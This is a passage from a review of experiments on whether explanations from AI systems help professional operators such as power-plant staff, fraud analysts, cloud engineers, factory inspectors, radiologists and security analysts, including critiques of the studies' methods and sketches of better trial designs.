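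The sessions took place outside the control room for safety reasons, and operators saw all the explanations together. The study is therefore better suited to finding misunderstandings than to showing which explanation helped most.

### The Boxberg power plant

Five operators at the Boxberg power plant in Germany judged feature importance much more favourably. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for them as part of the same EXPLAIN project, described in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*. It uses a neural network trained to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves abnormally, the network reproduces the readings badly, and the size of the error for each sensor shows how much that sensor contributed to the anomaly.

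The dashboard offers five types of explanation:

- similar anomalies from the past
- a ring chart of each sensor's contribution
- a graph comparing a sensor's actual readings with the network's estimate of normal ones
- the alarms that occurred during the anomaly
- a short text summarising the other four

In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees to people who had been there for decades. They rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

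All five gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send someone to look for the fault. Most gave the same rating to the comparison with normal readings, which currently takes many manual steps. Operators valued the alarms because the dashboard picked out the ones related to the anomaly, so they didn't have to search for them. The researchers had doubted that the alarms would add anything, since the control system already displays them. Nobody rated the text, because the researchers added it after the interviews in response to a suggestion. Dix and colleagues still say the results confirm the value of five techniques, including the text.

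The contrast between the ring chart and the importance matrix probably has two causes. First, a large slice of the ring means that a sensor's readings are abnormal, but a high score in the matrix means that the model relies heavily on a sensor, which may not indicate a fault. Second, the studies used different methods. The Boxberg operators heard a presentation and then rated how helpful each element was, while the mining and pulp operators had to interpret the screen unaided, which exposed their misreadings.

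Another reason for caution about the ratings is that operators often do not distinguish between how well a model performs and how good its explanations are, according to the EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), which recommends evaluating the two separately. The Boxberg operators may have liked the ring chart partly because they liked the idea of an early warning.

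The Boxberg interviews offer evidence both for and against giving each role its own explanation. The charts labelled sensors with industry codes, which experienced control-room operators can read but young field operators may not be able to, so the researchers added a tool that translates the codes. But the field operators did not ask for a separate mobile app, because they discuss anomalies with their control-room colleagues in front of the same screens before going out. People who have to agree on what to do may be better off with one explanation that they can all see and understand.

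### Siemens: different explanations for different steps

Siemens researchers addressed the dispute more directly, beginning with energy engineers, who maintain buildings and keep them comfortable at a reasonable cost. Even within this one role, they needed different explanations for different steps of their work, so the researchers rejected the idea that one explanation fits all.

They had also assumed that engineers must trust an explanation before they can understand it, and understand it before they can act on it. After the study, they proposed that trust instead depends on both understandability and actionability. A designer following this new order would open an explanation with the fault and a workable response, rather than with reassurance such as the system's accuracy record. The new order is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving some engineers an explanation with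 a usable next step and others the same explanation without one, then comparing their trust after several weeks of work.

*How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (Degen, Budnik and colleagues, 2023) is about model managers, who monitor AI systems that check quality in factories. The researchers took ten participants through a mock-up of an incident. A factory had changed its soldering paste, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and missed faults, had dropped from 61% to 37%. One screen listed the incidents, and four others showed the drop, its likely causes, suggested actions and, after the manager had chosen an action, whether it had worked.

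The researchers asked which screen best helped participants understand the incident, trust the system, start a response and check the result. Asking about each step separately is more informative than asking for one overall rating. The researchers conclude that managers need facts about both the factory, such as the new paste, and the AI system, such as the falling score. The last screen is also a useful idea for other operators, because people who can see whether earlier advice worked have better grounds for trusting the next piece.

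*How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* also compared eight ways of presenting confidence. In one, the system picked the most likely item and showed no confidence. Others labelled each item "high", "medium" or "low" with a short reason, or gave a percentage based on how many points on a checklist the item met. The checklist partly addresses the complaint of the security manager who wanted to know where a percentage came from.

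In a later study, Degen and colleagues asked 12 data scientists at Siemens to criticise draft explanations for an imagined system that builds and maintains AI models. The participants wanted different information for each task. For building a model, they wanted to know how the system had ranked the candidates, and to see interim results so that they could drop the unpromising ones. For maintaining a model, they wanted real-world evidence of the problem, a list of the affected components, and any recurring patterns, such as a score that falls every Monday morning. A second study, also with 12 participants, examined which content served purposes such as comparing options or judging accuracy.

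These studies make a good case that needs vary by step, but the method made that finding likely. In the data-scientist study, the researchers first listed the tasks and then worked out what content each one required, so differences were almost bound to emerge. The participants were also commenting on mock-ups and diagrams, not handling real incidents. The results show that people can name different needs for different steps, but not that they would work worse with the same explanation at every step.

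### On-call engineers

Cloud engineers have mostly rated AI systems' suggestions of what caused a failure. These suggestions explain the incident, but not why the model produced them. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues reported on models they had trained on past incidents at Microsoft. They contacted the engineers responsible for 50 recent incidents, and 25 agreed to an interview.

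For each OpenAI model, the engineers chose the best of five suggestions, or none. They rated it from 1 to 5 for correctness, which meant being helpful and relevant in view of the actual cause or repair, and for readability. Two older, smaller models gave only one suggestion each. These are some of the average ratings:

| Source of the suggestion | Cause: correctness | Cause: readability | Repair: correctness | Repair: readability |
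|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small older model | 1.56 | 3.56 | 1.60 | 2.88 |
| Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model | 2.56 | 3.80 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Highest rating given to any OpenAI model for each incident | 3.52 | 4.52 | 4.04 | 4.64 |

An explanation can be clear without being relevant. RoBERTa, for example, tended to write generic sentences, such as that there was a bug in the code, which are easy to read but no use to an engineer. The last row makes the models look more useful than they would be in practice, because it counts only the best-rated model for each incident, and the engineers already knew the answer when they chose. During a real failure, an engineer would have to find the good suggestion among the bad ones without knowing the answer. One interviewee worried that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer.

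Ahmed and colleagues also asked how useful language models were for resolving incidents overall. They report that more than 70% of the engineers gave a score of 3 or above, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and only 41% gave a 4 or 5. The published counts add up to 27 people, not 25. The scores are now out of date because AI models have improved enormously, but the engineers' worry about wrong suggestions still applies to any system that makes mistakes.

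For *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Roy, Zhang and colleagues spent four weeks with one team on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They built an agent that could search the team's guides and query its databases, then demonstrated it on a small set of incidents. In one incident, a setting on a group of servers no longer matched the central record. The alarm was false if no customers were using the servers; otherwise, an engineer had to start a repair.

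The agent consistently recognised the false alarm but did not reliably handle the case that needed a repair, because it had trouble filtering the results of a database query. Engineers could see where it had gone wrong and correct it. Roy and colleagues point out that even if a system guessed the right answer without running the checks, the engineer would still have to run them to verify it. The most useful explanation for these engineers may therefore be the queries and their results, which they can inspect directly, along with a way to intervene. This is evidence about how one team works, and it doesn't measure how much the display helped because the team gave comments but no ratings.

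*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, describes RCACopilot, a Microsoft system that collects diagnostic information, predicts the category of an incident's cause and writes an explanatory narrative. Its predictions were up to 76.6% accurate. The paper reports over four years of use only for the component that collects the information. Engineers evidently find that component worth having, but its long use doesn't show whether the narrative is valuable.

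Two benchmarks test the AI systems themselves. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) compares predicted causes and repairs with those that engineers recorded in incident reports. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 tasks that involve repairing a running application, and checks whether the application works properly afterwards. A high score on either would show that a system can diagnose or fix failures, but not what an engineer needs to see before approving a repair.

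### Would one explanation do?

The working operators in these studies mostly agree that explanations should start with evidence about the system they run and with where to look or what to do next. Security analysts asked for past incidents and normal behaviour, power-plant operators asked for normal readings and related alarms, and the Azure team relied on guides and database results. Few wanted to start with how the model works internally. This supports a common core for explanations, although its content would have to come from each organisation's own records.

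The groups differ in how much more detail they want and when they want it. Rastogi et al. and Zhang et al. both recommend a short overview with further detail on request. This design is sensible, but a busy analyst may never open the detail, so someone still has to decide whether everyone gets the same overview.

Interviews are unlikely to settle this, because role and task usually go together. Tier-1 analysts do triage and tier-3 analysts trace hidden attacks, so a difference between their answers could come from either. A trial could separate the two by having both groups do both tasks, with a short and a detailed version of the explanation. Suppose the shares of correct decisions were as follows (the numbers are invented):

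| Analysts and task | Short version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, triage | 84% | 76% |
| Tier 3, triage | 90% | 83% |
| Tier 1, tracing an attack | 52% | 61% |
| Tier 3, tracing an attack | 70% | 81% |

Here both tiers do better with the short version for triage and the detailed version for tracing, so the display should depend on the task, not the analyst's tier. If the short version had helped only tier 1, tier would matter too. If one version had been better in all four rows, the centre could use it for everyone, even if some analysts gained less from it. The researchers should also ask the analysts which version they prefer, because they may not choose the one that helps them make better decisions.

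## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

The best experiments with professionals had mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions compared with the AI's output alone. Fraud analysts got no measurable benefit from explanations, but factory workers and radiologists made better decisions with them.

### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's fraud score as well, and 300 with the score and each of three kinds of feature attribution, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed six inputs, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

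The analysts were right on 62% of payments with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the explanations. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher with SHAP, the best of the three explanation methods, than with the score alone. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 0 to 18 points, so the true gain could be large or negligible. The analysts were most accurate without AI, but they took about 60 seconds per payment, compared with 45 when they saw the score.

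Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The new experiment differed in several ways:

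- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate among those the analysts review, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as accept or reject it.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two placebo conditions showed random inputs, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of the payment.
- The main measure was money lost, not accuracy.

The researchers counted a missed fraud of $100 as a loss of $300, because it attracts more fraud and penalties from card companies. They counted blocking a legitimate $100 payment as a loss of $80, and approving one as a gain of $400, including the customer's future purchases. The score is the total loss as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Accuracy would have been a poor measure. Someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts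 were in any condition, but would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue if all the payments were the same size.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
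| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

None of the real explanations significantly changed losses or accuracy compared with the score alone, and they did no better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. SHAP added 16 seconds, but about 6 of those came from slightly more frequent escalations, each of which was counted as ten minutes. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

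If the decisions are treated as independent, SHAP's effect on accuracy is probably between roughly −5 and +5 points, so a large gain is unlikely. Its effect on the share of frauds caught is much less certain because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the drop from 49% to 38% could be chance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the change in results to the more realistic design. The fraud rate probably mattered, but its effect on how accuracy is calculated doesn't fully explain the change. In the first experiment, adding the score made the analysts catch less fraud (25% instead of 36%) and block more legitimate payments (20% instead of 16%), which would lower accuracy at any fraud rate. In the second, they caught about as much fraud as before and blocked fewer legitimate payments (12% instead of 19%), which would raise accuracy, again at any fraud rate. So the analysts used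 the score differently, or the first experiment's score-only result was unusually bad by chance. Either way, the explanations in the first experiment looked helpful mainly because the score-only result was so poor.

The second experiment is the better evidence, but it depends on only three people, who all went through the conditions in the same order. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos were the last, so practice may explain why they were faster with random inputs than with SHAP.

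### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is the result of one comparison, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An experiment with several conditions or measures could supply several effect sizes.

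People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% range 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% range −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations as a result, which goes further than their evidence supports. Their analysis included experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, whether or not they compared the same AI with and without an explanation. It therefore mostly compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and that had different tasks and participants. It cannot show what would happen if a security centre added explanations to its existing alerts. The results also varied greatly, and the researchers suspect that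 explanations work better with some types of AI than others but had too few studies to test this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, likewise found both positive and negative effects of explanations and uncertainty displays, although 76 of its 87 comparisons of people with and without AI favoured using AI.

The results may vary partly because only some experiments let participants learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, range −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, range −0.18 to 0.48).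 Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This makes sense, because people who find out which outputs were wrong can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. But only 24 of the 172 effect sizes with explanations involved feedback, and no experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only a correlation. If the result holds, explanations may be less useful to tier-1 analysts, who may never learn whether an alert they closed was a real attack.

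### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland did a copy of their real task, inspecting 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the AI's quality score alone or that score with a heatmap colouring the parts of the board that looked abnormal. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one.

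| | Circuit boards, score only | Circuit boards, score and heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards the workers rejected and the share of good ones they approved. The heatmap raised it by 7.7 points (range 3.3 to 12.0) in the factory and 4.7 points (range 1.1 to 8.3) for the X-rays, without slowing anyone down.

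The AI alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards. Workers with the heatmap scored only 0.7 points higher than the AI, while workers without it scored 7 points lower. Most of the heatmap's benefit came from preventing workers from making the AI's results worse, which is still useful if the company needs a person to make the final decision.

The two groups of professionals improved in different ways. Factory workers with the heatmap accepted more right outputs and rejected more wrong ones, so it would have helped them however accurate the AI was. Radiologists with the heatmap accepted more right outputs but also more wrong ones, which means it increased their over-reliance on the AI. They made 9.7 more correct decisions for every 100 right outputs and 6.9 fewer for every 100 wrong ones. At these rates, the heatmap would improve their overall accuracy whenever the AI was right on more than about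 42% of X-rays, which is easy to achieve.

Senoner and colleagues did not include a placebo, so their experiments show that heatmaps helped, but not whether people used them to understand the model or just to find the right part of the picture. An ordinary arrow pointing at the suspected defect might have worked just as well. The difference may not matter to a factory manager, but it matters when applying the result to fraud scores or login alerts, where the operator is not searching a picture.

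### Security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a simulated dashboard. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four in each style. They were right on 65% of alerts when they saw the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason.

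Every participant saw the AI's recommendation with some kind of explanation, so the experiment can suggest which style of explanation is best, but not whether any style is better than no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't give separate results for the analysts and the students, so the students could be responsible for much of the difference.

With 96 decisions per style, the 17-point gap between the best and worst styles has an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 29 points. The published statistics imply much more certainty. For them to be correct, people's scores must have varied by only about 9 points after accounting for the style and each person's overall performance. Yet someone who judges four alerts can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary and asks for larger trials in working security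 centres.

The results for ContextBuddy, the assistant that suggests which information to consult, look even better. Singh and colleagues report that their 13 participants' accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, from 65.4% to 86.5% (34 to 45 correct decisions out of 52). Their average time per alert fell by 24%, from 187 to 142 seconds.

However, these figures do not measure the effect of adding an explanation, because participants had SHAP explanations in both conditions. ContextBuddy replaced the full information about an alert with a selection from it, explained by a model trained on that selection. Participants received no recommended answer in either condition, although SHAP totals for each type of attack would have given them a hint. The gain came from choosing better information, and perhaps also from the change in the explanations.

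The improvement was also concentrated in one type of alert. Of the 11 extra correct decisions, seven were on false alarms for which the model's confidence was low. Nobody had judged these correctly without ContextBuddy. When participants could switch between the selected information and all of it, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so they may have been tired, but the extra information may also have distracted them. Only one of the 13 participants had used an intrusion detection system before, and an experienced analyst might already know what to ignore.

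### Operators who control a moving process

A control-room operator, unlike a factory inspector looking at a photograph, has to keep up with a process that changes while they think. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied such a task in two experiments, the second more demanding. The explanations, which described a specific weakness of the AI system instead of giving reasons for each output, improved performance. This approach is attractive for control rooms because operators can read about a weakness before their shift, when they have time.

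In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers tried an AI assistant in two traffic scenarios. They found its output easy to understand, rating it 4.1 out of 5 on average, but mostly said it was unlikely to change their decision. These are opinions rather than measured decisions, and an assistant that usually agrees with an experienced crew would rarely need to change their decisions.

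### Why the results differ

The most convincing reason for the mixed results is that operators can check some explanations much more easily than others. A factory worker can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see that a component is missing. A fraud analyst can confirm that a customer used an unusual browser, but that doesn't show whether the payment is fraudulent. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify the output.

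This account doesn't fully explain the radiologists' results. They could also look where the heatmap pointed, yet they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Presumably a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a missing component, and a coloured patch makes it look more suspicious. An explanation that points to evidence may therefore help people catch errors only if they can tell what the evidence means. When they can't, a bad explanation may do harm even if the AI is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct advice worsened decisions and left people with faulty reasoning that they kept using without the AI.

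Whether explanations help may also depend on how difficult the decision is. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites an experiment in which feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. According to that experiment's title, people can only verify when they know the answer. Senoner and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Without heatmaps, factory workers already overruled 86% of wrong outputs, compared with 58% for radiologists, and only the factory workers improved with heatmaps. But ContextBuddy helped most with alerts that everyone had previously got wrong, so better-chosen information may still help with difficult cases.

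The AI's accuracy relative to the operator's also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. These results concern AI advice in general and do not show that explanations work better for skilled people.

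For the fraud analysts, which cases they reviewed may have mattered more than overall accuracy. The retailer automatically approved 82% of payments and rejected 3%, and the analysts mostly reviewed those with scores in between. An explanation of an uncertain score may add little to the details already on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model used the same signals as the analysts. If so, the explanations would have had little of what Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework calls human-complementary value, and designing them better could not have helped much.

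The format of the explanation is a more likely cause of this pattern than time pressure alone. Factory workers had only about ten seconds per photograph and still benefited, while fraud analysts had longer and did not. People can take in a heatmap at a glance but have to read a list of six inputs. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* offers a similar account, based on three experiments, in which explanations help people follow the system's reasoning but also make the task more complex. Operators would benefit only when the first effect outweighs the second.

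The evidence on whether explanations help experts less than novices is inconsistent. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to people recruited online, the heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. In Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, written explanations helped 406 online workers recognise false news but made no difference to 27 journalists. The journalists had little to gain, because they were already right 88% of the time without help, compared with 75% for the AI. Each condition also had only eight to ten journalists, too few to detect a modest benefit. People wrote the explanations, which were therefore probably better than a real system's. Even so, the online workers followed the AI's mistakes more often than the journalists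 did. An operator's room for improvement may be a better guide than their job title to whether explanations will help.

### An experiment that could separate these reasons

All these comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways. The factory and fraud experiments had different tasks, formats, people and AI systems, and any of these could have caused the difference in results. Researchers would have to vary one condition at a time within the same job to separate their effects.

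They could begin with checking. Security analysts would triage old alerts with known outcomes, all with the AI's recommendation. Half the alerts would come with an explanation, and for half of each group the analysts could open the underlying logs. The shares of correct decisions might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
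| Analysts can open the logs | 74% | 82% |
| Analysts cannot open the logs | 68% | 69% |

The explanation adds 8 points when analysts can check it but only 1 point when they cannot. Most of its benefit therefore depends on checking.

The same experiment could include easy and hard alerts, with right and wrong AI recommendations for both. Other analysts would grade the alerts' difficulty beforehand, working without AI. Researchers could give some participants 30 seconds per alert and others three minutes, and tell only some of them the right answer after each decision. They could recruit both trainees and experienced analysts to test the effect of expertise. To test the effect of the AI's accuracy, researchers would need to assign different error rates to different participants, since frequent mistakes can make people suspicious.

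Two more groups would show what causes any gain. One would get a placebo explanation, as in the second fraud experiment. The other would get useful facts that the model did not use, such as the employee's travel calendar. If those facts helped as much as the explanation, the centre might benefit more from improving its records than from explaining its model.

The main obstacle to testing whether explanations help is the number of decisions needed. If analysts are right about 75% of the time, researchers need about 2,400 decisions, half with explanations and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain from explanations. To detect that the gain is 5 points larger when analysts can open the logs, they need about 9,400, or 94 alerts from each of 100 analysts. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same analyst are not independent. Few security centres employ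 100 analysts, so several would have to run the same experiment and pool their results.

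## Whether ratings and computed scores predict useful explanations

Few companies can run a trial with thousands of decisions every time they redesign an explanation. If analysts' ratings or a fidelity score predicted which explanation would do best in such a trial, a company could use that measure instead, and the three views of what counts as help would agree in practice. The measure would only have to rank explanations correctly by their effect on decisions. Research so far gives little reason to expect ratings or fidelity scores to do this, though few studies have tested it directly.

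### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied work similar to an operator's. SHAP needs a rule for handling inputs that are "not known", and they compared eight. For example, the zero rule sets an unknown input to zero. The joint-marginal rule draws each unknown input from past data independently of the others. The conditional rule draws from past cases similar to the current one.

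The 37 participants judged cases from five datasets, one of real card payments and four of public data on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. In a control condition, they had no explanation.

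The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If people call 70% of explanations clear, the odds of "clear" are 70 to 30, or 2.33. A version with an odds ratio of 1.52 has odds 1.52 times as high, or 3.55, so people call 78% of its explanations clear. With an odds ratio of 0.57, the odds fall to 1.33, and people call 57% clear.

In the table, the accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version to a baseline with no explanation. The clarity ratios compare each version to the average explanation, because clarity can't be rated without an explanation. Deletion and insertion are the fidelity scores.

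| Version of SHAP | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
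| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version measurably changed accuracy. The zero version had the best deletion score and was the least clear. The filtered conditional version had the best insertion score and was the second least clear. The clearest version, joint-marginal, tied for the worst insertion score. Across the eight versions, insertion score and clarity had a rank correlation of about −0.7, but eight versions are too few to support a strong conclusion.

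Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested the link case by case, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. None of the usual scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that people find short explanations easier. But the bar chart always had four bars, so sparser explanations were no shorter on the screen. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether showing analysts fewer inputs would help.

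Confidence was also a poor guide to quality. SHAP values are slow to compute, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them. The conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence the most, but their estimates agreed with a slower reference method about the most important input only 63% and 53% of the time, compared with at least 80% for the other versions. An odds ratio of 1.58 would mean, for example, an increase in the share of "strong" ratings from 40% to 51%.

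Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat higher confidence without higher accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias, or over-reliance. This is reasonable, but they did not report whether participants accepted more wrong outputs. Their claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the uniform version barely changed it.

The accuracy results don't rule out a worthwhile gain. Each condition had only about 415 reviews, and the 95% range for the joint-marginal version runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, that range would put their accuracy with them anywhere from 77% to 87%.

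The researchers also tested the scores only against clarity and confidence, so the study does not directly show whether fidelity predicts better decisions. They limit their conclusions to fast risk models that use tabular data and note that a controlled experiment cannot show how people learn and adapt over months. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study provides limited evidence about experts.

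Their practical advice shows how the measures can conflict. They recommend the conditional version for clarity, along with the marginal and joint-marginal versions, but also warn against it and the counterfactual version because both inflate confidence.

### How much fidelity people need

Eight versions of one method may be too similar for differences in fidelity to matter. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created much larger differences in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but didn't show whether to expect a peak or a valley. The task resembles that of a plant operator whose screen highlights part of a sensor's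 readings.

Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality level. In the best condition, the highlight covered the right part of the curve. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

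| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large losses of fidelity clearly did harm. The effect of a small loss is uncertain. The measured drop between 100% and 85% fidelity was 6.6 points, but the true effect could be anything from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. Many comparisons between explanation methods may involve differences of this size.

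People's accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%, but at 70% they were already right close to half the time, as they would be by guessing. The results therefore fit a steady decline to the level of guessing as well as they fit Baer and colleagues' interpretation, which is that there is a threshold above 70% below which further errors make little difference.

High fidelity also did not guarantee that explanations were useful. With perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, only 12 named the right pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to describe the pattern.

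Participants also rated the explanations on statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With perfect heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better (correlations from 0.28 to 0.43). With worse heatmaps, most correlations were close to zero. In the 70% and 55% groups, about two in five people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings may therefore be useful once a team has checked fidelity, but they are a poor way to detect low fidelity.

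Fidelity was especially likely to matter here because participants had no other way to find the pattern. An analyst who could consult logs and colleagues might recover from a misleading explanation, or might never look at it. Baer and colleagues measured prediction rather than decisions, and they had no group without heatmaps, so their study cannot show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies that compared real explanation methods on images. None found a clear link between fidelity scores and how well people did, and in one, explanations with better scores sometimes went with worse predictions. The methods also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of fidelity. In their own study, Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlight.

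### Explanations with nothing in them

A useful rating should at least distinguish a real explanation from an uninformative placebo. The idea of placebo explanations comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz. As Shymanski and colleagues summarise it, people accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience and consider its content carefully only when something prompts them to. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in an app that recommended healthy food. The placebos increased trust about as much as real explanations did, though the study was small.

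Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim a US state pension. They divided the participants equally among placebo explanations, informative explanations and no explanation. One placebo was that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative version was that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. After ten practice cases, participants did ten more without help. Their average error was 2.5 years after informative explanations, 3.1 after placebos and 2.9 after none.

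Satisfaction with the AI agent was nearly the same for both kinds of explanation. But two of the three statements in that measure were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, which doesn't directly test the explanations. Separate ratings of whether the explanations had helped were somewhat higher for the informative ones, but the study could not establish whether there was a real difference.

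People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), and so did people who were more satisfied with the practice session (−0.39). This is some support for asking specific questions. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing their errors and earnings during the test, so they may have rated the practice highly because they knew they had done well.

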